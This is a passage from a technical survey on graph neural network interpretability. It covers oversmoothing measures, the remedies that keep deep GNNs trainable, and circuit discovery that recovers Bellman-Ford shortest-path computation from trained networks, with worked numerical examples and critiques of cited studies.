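The most common measure is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences across all edges:

$$E(H) = \sum_{\{u,v\} \in \text{edges}} \lVert h_u - h_v \rVert^2$$

On a connected graph, it is zero only if all states are identical. A GCN's states can reach their limit without being identical, so Cai and Wang divide each state by $\sqrt{d_v}$ before taking differences, as Kormann and colleagues explain.

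The Rayleigh quotient is the energy divided by $\lVert H \rVert^2$, the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the states. It doesn't change when all the states are multiplied by the same nonzero number. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) gives the example of two neighbours with the values 10 and 12. Dividing both by 10 lowers the energy from 4 to 0.04, but the quotient stays the same.

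The effective rank, which Pertl and colleagues applied to feature directions, can also be computed for the matrix of node states. It is always 1 when each node has only one number, so we add a second coordinate to each node of the path to show a change. This coordinate starts at 1 on node 3 and at 0 on the other nodes. The table also includes the energy when each layer doubles all the numbers.

| Layers | Energy | Energy with doubling | Rayleigh quotient | Effective rank |
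|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 1.111 | 0.385 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 1.012 | 0.114 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 1.001 | 0.031 | 1.53 |

Doubling stops the energy from falling below 1, but the node states become alike just as quickly relative to their size. Doubling doesn't change the quotient or the effective rank.

Energy can also fall without any mixing. Park and colleagues measured untrained 128-layer networks and found that the usual measures fell exponentially even after they removed the aggregation, leaving an ordinary MLP. The starting weights and the ReLU were shrinking the states to zero. Aggregation alone lowered the measures much more slowly, and Park and colleagues conclude that its effect is marginal. But these measures depend on scale, so the comparison mainly shows that the states shrank faster than they mixed, not how alike they became relative to their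 size.

The Rayleigh quotient can also be misleading. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica found that the energy of a GCN collapsed with depth while its quotient stayed roughly flat, and they took this as a sign of rescaling rather than oversmoothing. But their formula uses plain differences, without dividing by $\sqrt{d_v}$. On a graph with uneven degrees, this quotient is above zero even for a fully oversmoothed GCN (0.029 on the path), so a flat curve can't rule out oversmoothing. The quotients of GAT and GraphSAGE, another common GNN, did fall, as expected for networks that average and so tend towards the uniform limit.

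A shared offset causes the opposite error. Adding 100 to every number in (1, 0, 0) leaves the differences between them unchanged but lowers the quotient from 1 to about 0.00003. The offset would not affect a linear probe with an intercept. An investigator should therefore subtract the average state before computing the quotient or the effective rank, and compare the results with and without this subtraction.

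Weights that preserve the length of every state don't prevent smoothing either. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) quotes a theorem by Kiani and colleagues that, for large graphs with random states and such weights, one graph convolution very probably lowers the quotient by an amount that depends on how many triangles the graph has. The states become smoother even though these weights are invertible and so destroy no information.

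### The case for rank

Zhang and colleagues argue that effective rank is a better measure than energy for three reasons. It ignores scale. It doesn't require knowing the limiting pattern, which biases and nonlinearities can change. And it can reveal a partial collapse, whereas a small but non-zero energy has no clear meaning. In one of their toy examples, 50 nodes have two-dimensional states that all lie on one line except for a single outlier. The outlier raises the energy from 0 to 13.25 but the effective rank only from 1 to 1.36.

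They also tested the measures on trained networks, training GCNs and GATs separately at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers on seven datasets. They then correlated accuracy with the logarithm of each measure at the last hidden layer, first subtracting 1 from the effective rank so that it would be zero at full collapse. The average correlation was 0.91 for effective rank, 0.40 for energy divided by the squared size of the states, and −0.72 for plain energy. The correlation for plain energy is strong but has the wrong sign for a measure of oversmoothing, because energy tended to rise as accuracy fell.

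Each correlation was computed from only eight depths, and any quantity that falls steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy if accuracy falls too. Ed-dib and Aboussalah repeated the test with seven architectures, two activation functions and 11 datasets. Effective rank's average absolute correlation with accuracy fell to 0.688. When they used the measures to detect drops in accuracy, effective rank had an AUC of 0.810, only slightly above the 0.780 of depth alone. But in a smaller set of comparisons between networks of equal depth on the same graph, its AUC was 0.846. Effective rank therefore carries some information beyond depth, though less than the first study suggested.

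Node states can have low rank and still hold useful information. Zhang and colleagues redefine oversmoothing as convergence to a low-rank matrix, but states that all lie on one line can still differ from node to node. For example, if a network runs Bellman-Ford perfectly with one number per node, its matrix of node states has rank 1 at every layer, yet that number is the distance the network is meant to find.

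A high rank also doesn't guarantee useful states. *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026) describes a GNN called HouseGNN that kept a high effective rank and a large energy on Cora at 128 layers, but its test accuracy was very low with one of its two activation functions. The states stayed far apart and used many directions, but their differences did little to distinguish the classes.

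## Oversmoothing in trained networks: how common it is and what prevents it

Plain GNNs usually get worse as researchers add layers. Many have blamed oversmoothing, while others blame problems with training or datasets in which distant nodes carry little information about a node's label. The cause matters for interpretability because each one affects the node states differently. If aggregation has mixed the nodes, the states in a deep layer have lost most of their differences. If the network never trained properly, we can learn little from its states about what a working network of that depth would compute.

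### Accuracy at different depths

Kormann and colleagues trained a GCN and three networks designed to resist oversmoothing, tuned the settings for each combination of network and dataset, and compared depths from 2 to 64 layers. PairNorm rescales the states to keep the total distance between nodes stable. GCNII mixes some of each node's initial state back in at every layer. G² learns how quickly each number in a state may change. These are the accuracies on the citation network Cora, in per cent:

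| Layers | GCN | GCN with PairNorm | GCNII | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.1 | 69.6 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 74.3 | 63.9 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| 8 | 36.0 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 74.2 |
| 16 | 31.9 | 43.0 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| 32 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| 64 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 76.3 | 72.8 |

The GCN scores exactly 31.9% at three depths, probably because it puts every document in the same class. GCNII is as accurate with 64 layers as with 2, but no network is more accurate than the two-layer GCN. Depth helps GCNII somewhat more on CiteSeer, where its accuracy rises from 76.0% to 77.6%, and on Roman-Empire, where it rises from 56.9% with two layers to 65.1% with four, then falls to 58.0% with 64.

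Kormann and colleagues conclude that oversmoothing matters little in practice. They suspect that accuracy often falls because the receptive field grows to include nodes irrelevant to the label. On Roman-Empire and Photo, the GCN's accuracy fell before the angles between its node states shrank, which fits this explanation. On Cora, both fell at eight layers.

Irrelevant distant nodes would explain why GCNII gains so little from depth. They explain the GCN's failure less well, since GCNII has the same receptive field, although its access to the initial states may help it ignore distant nodes. A network with too much irrelevant input should still fit its training labels, but Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, trained GCNs with up to 300 layers and found that training accuracy also fell with depth. They used the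 same low learning rate throughout, so tuning might have helped, but irrelevant distant nodes are unlikely to be the whole cause of the GCN's failure.

Some of GCNII's advantage is also unrelated to depth. On Roman-Empire, where nodes are words and labels are their grammatical roles, it beat the GCN by 15 points with only two layers. A word's role depends heavily on the word itself, and GCNII adds each node's initial representation back in at every layer.

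### States that shrink to zero

Park and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken shrinking states for mixing. In the untrained 128-layer networks described in the previous section, the differences between nodes fell exponentially with or without aggregation, but they fell much more slowly without ReLU.

The starting weights explain much of this. Common GNN libraries use Glorot initialisation, which gives the random weights of a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs a variance of $1/d$. In an ordinary linear layer, this keeps the mean square of the states constant on average, but ReLU then halves it. Over 128 layers, the mean square falls by a factor of $2^{128}$, and the size of a typical entry by $2^{64}$. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to compensate for ReLU. When Park and colleagues used it, the differences between nodes fell much more slowly.

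Aggregation alone can also smooth node features slowly on real graphs. The relevant eigenvalue was 1/2 on the three-node path, but Chen and colleagues report 0.996 for the largest connected part of Cora under mean aggregation. At that rate, the slowest-fading pattern over the nodes takes about 190 layers to halve. It keeps 94% of its size after 16 layers, by which point Kormann and colleagues' GCN had failed, so complete mixing cannot explain that failure. Other patterns fade faster, however, and the classes may depend on those.

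Park and colleagues then trained GCNs with up to 1,024 layers on eight datasets, with a lower maximum depth on two large ones. They added residual connections, batch normalisation, or both. Batch normalisation subtracts each coordinate's mean over the nodes and rescales it to a standard size. Each remedy reduced the loss of accuracy, and using both kept accuracy stable. A shallow network was still best on many datasets, but more layers helped on Squirrel, Chameleon and ogbn-arxiv.

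They conclude that the real problem is vanishing gradients, long familiar from other deep networks. But residual connections and batch normalisation also counteract mixing, so the success at 1,024 layers doesn't show which problem these remedies solved. Training deep GCNs with He initialisation and no other remedy would be a cleaner test, but Park and colleagues measured only how alike the states were in that case, not the accuracy after training.

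They also argue that a GCN can recover from oversmoothing, but their experiment shows recovery from identical node states, which are not the limit that a GCN approaches. They gave every node in a graph the same input features and trained networks on five datasets. GATs and MLPs failed, while GCNs reached at least 91.3% of their usual accuracy. On the three-node path, the GCN's aggregation turns (1, 1, 1) into (0.91, 1.15, 0.91), so the middle node differs from the ends after a single layer. If the states start in the degree-scaled limit, $(\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{3}, \sqrt{2})$, the aggregation returns the same numbers. Without biases or normalisation, no choice of weights lets a GCN with ReLU leave that pattern.

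### Doubling the weights

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica tested how much the diagnosis of oversmoothing depends on the scale of the weights. They ran several architectures on Cora with 50 random seeds, first with ordinary weight matrices and then with every matrix doubled. With ordinary weights, the Dirichlet energy fell with depth in the GCN, the GAT and GraphSAGE, but exploded in GIN. Doubling the weights reversed the trend for several architectures, including the GCN, whose energy then exploded.

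In a GCN with ReLU and no biases, doubling every weight matrix multiplies the states after $\ell$ layers by $2^\ell$ and the energy by $4^\ell$. After ten layers, the energy is about a million times higher. If the readout is linear and has no bias, the class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

The GCN's Rayleigh quotient, which ignores scale, stayed almost flat both times, so the two measures gave conflicting results for the same network. In some other architectures, doubling the weights stabilised the quotient, so doubling did more than rescale the states. In a GAT, for example, larger states can make the attention scores differ more, so each node attends mainly to fewer neighbours and averages less.

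The measures also disagreed in networks that Kormann and colleagues had tuned and trained. The GCN's energy did not fall exponentially, but the angles between states shrank somewhat. The researchers infer that the states grew longer while pointing in increasingly similar directions. This fits poorly with the explanation by Park and colleagues, in which states shrink to zero. Shrinking states may still have hindered the early stages of training.

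Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that accuracy depends on whether the classes remain separable. If the nodes of each class converge to a different point, the states lose most of their variety, but classification is still perfect. They also cite an experiment in which GCNs lost accuracy with depth whether or not they had biases. The energy collapsed only in the GCNs without biases, so a bias can keep the energy above zero without keeping the classes separable.

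Studies disagree about whether oversmoothing persists after training. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica cite a report by Cong and colleagues (2021) that found oversmoothing only when the weights were frozen at their initial values. Chen and colleagues also found it in trained networks, where the differences between nodes still fell exponentially in 300-layer GCNs. Both results could be right if very deep plain GCNs barely learn, because their weights would then stay close to their initial values.

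### How smoothed errors can stop training

Large enough weights can counteract smoothing, so a GNN could in principle learn to keep its node representations distinct, but plain deep GNNs generally don't. *Backward Oversmoothing* (Keriven, 2025) explains how aggregation itself could prevent a deep network from learning.

During training, backpropagation sends errors from the output back towards the input. Let layer $k$ compute $H^{(k)} = P X^{(k-1)} W^{(k)}$ and then apply an activation function $\rho$ to get $X^{(k)}$. The errors $B^{(k)}$ are the derivatives of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $H^{(k)}$, with one row per node. They follow the rule

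$$B^{(k)} = \rho'(H^{(k)}) \odot \big(P^\top B^{(k+1)} (W^{(k+1)})^\top\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^{(k)}} = (P X^{(k-1)})^\top B^{(k)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each step back multiplies the errors by $P^\top$, so aggregation mixes the errors as well as the states.

Suppose the nodes of the three-node path have targets 1, 0 and −1, and their deep states are so alike that every node gets the same prediction. The best shared prediction is 0, which the last layer learns easily, and it leaves errors of (−1, 0, 1). Ignoring weights and activations, one step back turns these into (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and ten steps turn them into about (−0.001, 0, 0.001). If the shared prediction were 1 instead, the errors would start at (0, 1, 2) and approach (0.86, 1.29, 0.86), which is their sum, 3, multiplied by the fixed weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

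The early layers therefore learn only from the sum of the errors, which the last layer has already brought to zero. In the layers near the output, the individual errors are still large, but the node states are almost identical, so the gradient again depends only on the sum. Every layer stops learning while the network still predicts no better than the average target.

Keriven proves that once the last layer of a sufficiently deep GNN has finished training, the gradients of all its layers are close to zero. The proof assumes that the forward states oversmooth, that the weights are not too large and that the activation is smooth, which excludes ReLU. It covers only networks without residual connections or normalisation.

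An ordinary MLP does not always have this problem. Keriven constructs one whose last layer has finished training while another layer still has a gradient of size 1. This contradicts the view of Park and colleagues that deep GNNs have only the usual difficulties of deep networks. Keriven also constructs a GNN whose errors oversmooth although every layer has a gradient of size 1, so oversmoothed errors and vanishing gradients are separate phenomena.

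But the theorem doesn't explain why a 16-layer GCN fails on Cora. The depth it requires grows as $1/\log(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ measures how slowly the graph mixes. With Cora's value of 0.996 and weights that don't stretch the states, reducing the gradients to 0.01 takes about 2,500 layers, ignoring constants. This is a worst-case guarantee, so gradients may fade much earlier. Still, on slowly mixing graphs, poor starting weights are the more likely cause of failure at a depth of a few dozen layers. Smoothed errors should matter more at greater depth or on graphs that mix quickly.

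### Residual connections

Chen and colleagues analyse ordinary residual connections, which link each layer to the next, in linear networks with random weights. Node $v$'s new state is

$$h_v' = h_v + \alpha\, W \sum_u P_{vu} h_u$$

Without the residual term, the graph alone determines how fast the differences between nodes shrink relative to the size of the states. With it, the rate also depends on the weights. On the three-node path with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a single weight of 1, the common value grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer and the difference between the ends by a factor of 1.05. After ten layers, the difference has kept 63% of its relative size, compared with 0.1% under plain averaging. After 100 layers it has kept only 1%, so in this case the residual connection slows the mixing but doesn't stop it.

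If the weight is −1, each layer multiplies the common value by 0.9, the difference between the ends by 0.95, and the pattern (3, −4, 3) by 1.017. The nodes stay different, so a similarity measure would show no collapse. But almost every input eventually approaches a multiple of (3, −4, 3), so the differences between nodes end up depending little on their starting values.

In the trained 300-layer networks with residual connections, the absolute differences between nodes stayed well above zero, and training losses were lower than in plain GCNs. Chen and colleagues note that their theory does not cover nonlinear activations or trained weights.

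GCNII instead counters oversmoothing by mixing part of the initial state back in at every layer. On the path, this also keeps the input readable. With a share of 0.1 for the initial state and no learned weights, the rule is $h' = 0.9\,P h + 0.1\,h^{(0)}$. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the states settle at about (0.395, 0.261, 0.213). Recovering the input from these numbers requires magnifying the most faded pattern by a factor of 11.5, however many layers there are. Undoing ten layers of plain averaging requires magnifying it by a factor of about 60 million.

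Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, prove that a linear network with suitable weights can produce any combination of the initial features and their repeated aggregations, but no other states. With random weights, the network very probably keeps part of the initial signal. Keeping that signal doesn't help if all nodes start with the same features.

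### Normalisation

Scholkemper and colleagues also prove that batch normalisation alone prevents complete collapse in linear networks. If each state has $k$ numbers, the node states approach the space spanned by the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the aggregation matrix, after a correction for subtracting the mean. With 32 numbers per state on Cora's 2,708 nodes, 32 patterns over the nodes would remain. The graph determines these patterns, so Scholkemper and colleagues call the limit memoryless. An investigator who finds clear differences between nodes in this limit could learn more about their place in the graph than about their features.

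Batch normalisation raised a 20-layer GCN's accuracy on Cora from 46.0% to 84.0%, but a 20-layer GIN's only from 28.2% to 31.4%. Part of the reason may be that batch normalisation subtracts the mean. In a graph where all nodes have the same features and the same number of neighbours, all states are equal, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. On other graphs, it weakens some of the structural information that message passing gathers. Scholkemper and colleagues therefore designed a normalisation layer that learns what to subtract, and with it the 20-layer GIN reached 83.8%. A 20-layer GAT scored 79.2% without any normalisation, so this depth doesn't make every unnormalised network inaccurate.

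Keeping the nodes a fixed distance apart is a weaker safeguard. In an untrained linear GCN with 256 layers, PairNorm held the usual measure of distance constant, but the rank of the node states still collapsed, so the nodes differed only along a single pattern.

### Replacing ReLU

Another remedy changes the activation function. *Beyond ReLU* (Turan, Abel and colleagues, ICML, 2026) studies the layer $x' = \phi(wAx)$, where $x$ holds one number per node, $w$ is a single weight and $\phi$ is the activation.

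For a single node without neighbours, this reduces to $x' = \phi(wx)$. If $\phi$ is the sine function and $w$ is between 0 and 1, repeated layers bring $x$ to zero. When $w$ is just above 1, zero is unstable and $x$ settles near $\pm\sqrt{6(w-1)/w^3}$, or about ±0.67 for $w = 1.1$. Tanh also has this change in stable states, called a bifurcation, but with ReLU a positive $x$ grows without limit once $w$ exceeds 1.

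On a graph, the two new stable states are approximately $\pm a\,u$, where $u$ is the leading eigenvector of $A$ and $a$ depends on $w$. For a GCN's aggregation on a connected graph, $u$ is the degree-scaled pattern, which is also the limit in Oono and Suzuki's theorem. Turan and colleagues present this as an escape from oversmoothing. Sine does keep the states from shrinking to zero, but close to the threshold they still converge to a pattern set by the graph. Only the sign depends on the input, so the limiting states hold at most one bit of information about the input.

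Sine and tanh networks nevertheless kept their accuracy on Cora up to 64 layers when their starting weights were above the threshold. A ReLU network with equally large weights kept its energy above zero but remained inaccurate. Degree alone would reveal little about a document's topic, so the accurate networks can't have been in the limiting state. Training may have moved them away from it, or 64 layers may have been too few to reach it on a graph that mixes so slowly. On standard benchmarks with shallower networks, replacing ReLU with sine gave about the same results as a plain GCN. The larger gains came from adding a learned filter that can favour other patterns across the nodes.

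### Accuracy is not readability

A deep network can be accurate even if its states hold little of the original input. In the experiment with identical features, the GCNs were not given the words in Cora's documents, so no probe could have found those words at any layer. Their accuracy was still at least 91.3% of normal.

GCNII has the opposite problem. It mixes the initial states back in at every layer, so a probe for input features may succeed at layer 60 even if layers 3 to 59 contribute nothing. An investigator would have to remove or alter individual layers to find out which ones the answer depends on. A similar problem arises without any depth in the particle simulations described in the section on hidden coordinates, where networks with similar errors differed completely in whether individual message components could be read as forces.

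A network whose node states stay distinct can still be hard to interpret, because it can use arbitrary coordinates, put several features in overlapping directions, or divide a result among several nodes. We can't conclude from distinct states that a shortest-path network computes distances, let alone that it uses the Bellman-Ford rule.

The experiments on depth described here measured accuracy, similarity, rank or gradients, but none trained probes for intermediate results or searched for circuits at different depths. Beylich and colleagues came closer by decoding GraphCast layer by layer, but they studied a single network of fixed depth. A direct test could train shortest-path networks with 4 to 64 layers, with and without each remedy, and compare their states with the Bellman-Ford values round by round. It would also need interventions, because residual connections could keep a distance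 decodable after the network had stopped using it.

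## Circuit discovery: recovering shortest-path algorithms from trained networks

He et al. trained a two-layer GNN on shortest paths and found that 10 of its 18,240 connections carry out the Bellman-Ford rule on their own. This is the strongest evidence so far that a learned graph algorithm can be read from a network's weights. But the result depended heavily on the training, which removed most of the obstacles before the search for a circuit began.

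### Attribution patching

Activation patching changes one connection and runs the network again, so testing every connection in this network takes 18,240 runs per input. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to the connections of language models.

The method compares a clean input with a corrupted one, in which the investigator has altered the information the task depends on. Suppose neuron $i$ has the value $z_i$ on the clean input and $z_i'$ on the corrupted one, and feeds neuron $j$ through the weight $W_{ij}$. If $j$ receives the corrupted value while everything else stays clean, its total input $a_j$ changes by $W_{ij}(z_i' - z_i)$. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ gives the estimated effect:

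$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx W_{ij}\,(z_i' - z_i)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j}$$

The network runs once on each input, and one backward pass supplies all the slopes. The formula in He and colleagues' paper leaves out $W_{ij}$. This omission is correct for language models, where one module's output is added to the next module's input. Between single neurons, however, the formula would give a score even to a connection with a weight of zero.

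The estimate assumes the loss is linear, so it can be badly wrong for a minimum. When node $b$ in the four-node example takes the minimum of 4 and 3, changing the 4 to 1 would lower the result by 2. But the gradient for the larger value is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over a series of steps from one input to the other. Between 4 and 1, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest, so the estimate is $-3 \times 2/3 = -2$, which is correct. In a whole network, EAP-IG changes all the inputs together, so it is usually not exact.

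In a small language model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Ranking connections by these estimates still recovered known circuits better overall than a slower method based on activation patching. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinearities after the patched component. They correct it with second derivatives, but their analysis assumes a smooth function. When a network takes a minimum, the first and second derivatives are both zero for any value that is not the smallest, so the correction would change nothing for that value.

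Attribution scores are therefore better for choosing candidates than for measuring effects. He and colleagues use them to choose candidates, then test each circuit directly by running it alone and by removing it.

### Scores and paths on a graph

MINAR adapts attribution patching to GNNs in three ways. First, the corrupted graph keeps the same nodes and edges, so every activation has a counterpart in the clean run. For shortest paths, the source normally starts at 0 and all other nodes start at 1,000, which stands for infinity. The corrupted input swaps these values and sets every edge length to zero.

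Second, MINAR gives each connection a single score, although the connection is active at every node. It averages the estimated effects over the nodes of each graph, then over the graphs, and takes the absolute value at the end:

$$S_{ij} = \left| \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{|V_G|} \sum_{v \in V_G} W_{ij}\,(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v})\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j^{\,v}} \right|$$

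Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of graphs used for scoring, $V_G$ is the set of nodes in graph $G$, and $v$ marks the values at one node. The weight is restored here too.

Third, MINAR builds the circuit from complete paths. It takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, finds the input-to-output path through it that has the highest total score, and adds that whole path. It repeats this a chosen number of times. Keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave fragments that receive no input or never reach the output. Adding whole paths avoids this, but can also bring in weak connections that serve only to complete a path.

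### Ten connections

He and colleagues used the training setup of Nerem and colleagues. The network has two message-passing layers with minimum aggregation, and its message and update functions are MLPs with 64 hidden neurons. They trained it with an L1 penalty on the weights to carry out two rounds of Bellman-Ford on graphs of up to six nodes, and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes.

The circuit has five connections in each layer. Four are part of an eight-connection chain from the starting value to the answer, and the fifth brings in the edge length.

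| Part of each layer | Connections | Step of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's number and edge length into one hidden neuron | 2 | Compute $x_u + w_{uv}$ |
| Hidden neuron to message | 1 | Pass the total on |
| Aggregation | none | Take the minimum |
| Update function | 2 | Pass the result to the next round |

The ReLUs have no effect on this chain because all its values are positive or zero. Every node counts as its own neighbour at distance zero, so the minimum already includes the node's old value, and comparing against it needs no extra connections.

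The test loss adds up the relative errors of all nodes within two steps of the source and averages the totals over graphs. It is 0.0578 for the full network, 0.0545 for the circuit alone and about 21,871 for the network without the circuit. The loss divides the true distance by the predicted one, so predictions near zero make the last figure very large. This high loss shows that the remaining 18,230 connections can't compute distances, but its exact size means little.

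He and colleagues also recovered the same minimal circuit of ten connections with a much simpler method. They ranked connections by the size of their weights, without using corrupted inputs or gradients. The L1 penalty had already made the important connections stand out. Only the method that used the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight missed the minimal circuit, needing 12 connections.

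In an earlier version of the experiment, nodes didn't count as their own neighbours, so the update function had to compare the old value with the best offer from a neighbour. MINAR found a circuit of 17 connections, and the weights showed how the network made this comparison:

$$\min(x, y) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$$

If the neighbour's offer $x$ is 5 and the old value $y$ is 3, the ReLU gives 2 and the result is $5 - 2 = 3$. If $x$ is smaller than $y$, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is $x$. The learned version is approximate. Its ReLU receives $0.5905x - 0.6102y$, so the correction starts only when the offer exceeds the old value by about 3%. Separate neurons carry the offer and the correction, so someone looking for one "distance neuron" between the two layers could miss half of the calculation.

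### Why this training leads to Bellman-Ford

The circuit has 10 non-zero weights, the minimum that Nerem and colleagues predict. They prove that a network with $L$ layers and $m$-layer MLPs needs at least $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights to learn $K$ rounds from their training graphs. For $L = m = K = 2$, this is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

Their loss is the average error plus a small penalty $\eta$ for every non-zero weight. The proof has three main steps:

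1. Ten weights are enough, because they can implement Bellman-Ford with no error.
2. Fewer are not enough. One training graph, a single edge, can be fitted only if every layer of both update functions has a non-zero weight, which takes four. Another requires two rounds in which the messages use both a node's number and an edge length, which takes six.
3. A network with so few weights can only be a chain of the kind in the table above. The remaining training graphs then fix its constants.

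If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, every predicted distance is within a factor of $1 \pm M\epsilon$ of the true two-round result, where $M$ is the number of nodes the training loss covers. This holds on graphs of any size, provided $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$, $\eta$ is small enough, and the edge lengths add up to less than the number used to represent infinity.

The theorem does not cover the training either group used. Its loss counts non-zero weights, which gradient descent can't minimise directly, so both groups penalised the sum of absolute weights (the L1 penalty) instead. He et al. overstate the result when they write that L1 training must produce the algorithm. But the minimum of the theorem's loss is known, so one can check afterwards whether a trained network comes close enough to it, and Nerem et al. report that theirs did.

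They also trained the same network without the penalty and tested both on larger graphs. They ran each two-round network three times in a row to get six rounds. The table lists the test errors.

| Rounds and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two rounds, L1 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six rounds, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
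| Six rounds, L1 | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

Without the L1 penalty, the network's error grows three- to fivefold when it is run repeatedly, while the L1 network stays accurate. A network can therefore predict distances fairly well without having learned a step it can repeat reliably.

The penalty also removes most of the freedom to choose hidden coordinates. In the sparse solution, the first layer multiplies both the starting number and the edge length by some positive number $a$, and the second layer divides by $a$. The intermediate state is therefore the distance multiplied by $a$, which a reader can easily convert back.

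Two other papers extend these guarantees. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives conditions under which training on finitely many graphs leads to correct answers on graphs of any size. These conditions cover shortest paths and a range of problems solved by dynamic programming, which builds solutions from those of smaller subproblems. For shortest paths, the paper replaces the count of non-zero weights with a differentiable penalty, which greatly reduces the size of the training set required. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that infinitely wide networks can learn an algorithm exactly when trained on its individual instructions. The width of the node features limits how large a graph these networks can process correctly.

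### A circuit that shrinks after the network works

He and colleagues' network performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 of its 20,000 passes through the training data, but the ten connections of the final circuit did not yet work on their own. MINAR found a working circuit of 73 connections at pass 1,000 and one of 31 at pass 2,000. The final ten-connection circuit appeared by pass 3,000. In the version where nodes were not their own neighbours, the smallest circuit took about 18,000 passes to appear.

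The test loss of the extracted circuits hardly changed during this time, going from 0.0578 with 73 connections to 0.0545 with ten. The early circuit already generalised, so the penalty was simplifying a working computation rather than removing memorised answers. Test loss therefore does not show when a network has become easy to interpret, and someone who stopped training when it levelled off would have had to interpret seven times as many connections.

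### Reachability from a threshold on distance

He and colleagues then trained a network to compute distances and, at the same time, to determine whether each node can be reached from the source within two steps. The usual method for the second task is breadth-first search, which spreads a mark from the source to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. The network did not use the starting mark it was given for this task and used the distance instead.

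The circuit has 11 connections out of 18,432, one more than for distances alone. The extra connection leads from the neuron that holds the distance, $h$, to the reachability output:

$$\text{output} = -0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

A positive output means "reachable", so the network classifies a node as reachable whenever $h$ is below about 9.04. Nodes that the source can't reach in two steps have values of around 1,000 before rescaling, far above the threshold.

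The full network classified every node in the test set correctly, although the test graphs were much larger than the training graphs and had different shapes. The tests didn't expose the shortcut because every reachable node in them had a distance below the threshold. According to the formula, if $h$ equals the distance, the network will classify a neighbour joined to the source by an edge of length 10 as unreachable. A test with longer edges would expose this error, but edge lengths have nothing to do with reachability, so there is little reason to try one before seeing the formula.

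The circuit's 11 connections alone answer reachability with 98.3% accuracy, against 100% for the full network. Removing them lowers accuracy to 82.0%, the same as calling every node reachable. The circuit thus provides about nine tenths of the improvement over that baseline, and other connections must provide the rest.

### Easier and harder conditions for reading

The shortest-path experiments avoid several of the obstacles described earlier. The network uses the same aggregation as the algorithm. Each node has to hold only one number, so there is little need for superposition. The L1 penalty favours putting that number in a single neuron, much as it made messages readable in the particle simulations. The source's starting value helps distinguish nodes, and two layers are too few for severe oversmoothing. The investigators also knew which algorithm to look for.

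Some obstacles remain. MINAR has to average over nodes, and following a particular shortest path requires the states of several nodes. When He and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starts, they found circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

In the second, harder case study, one GNN learns seven tasks from a benchmark of textbook algorithms. Each task has its own input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer network with maximum aggregation and 99,712 connections. This network runs repeatedly until the task is finished. The table gives the GNN's accuracy on graphs of 16 nodes, the largest size used in training, and on graphs of 80 nodes.

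| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Shortest paths (Bellman-Ford) | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Nodes whose removal disconnects the graph | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Edges whose removal disconnects the graph | 78.68% | 88.22% |

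To judge the circuits, He and colleagues use two fidelity scores. Positive fidelity is meant to measure whether the circuit is necessary, and negative fidelity whether it is sufficient. Their printed formulas are the wrong way round. They subtract from 1 the share of nodes where the answer changes, so removing a useless circuit would get the highest positive fidelity. *GraphFramEx* (2022), the source of the scores, subtracts the share where the answer stays the same. With $\Phi$ for the full network, $\Phi^{\setminus C}$ for the network without circuit $C$, and $\Phi^{C}$ for the circuit alone, the correct versions are

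$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v = \Phi_v^{\setminus C}\}, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v = \Phi_v^{C}\}$$

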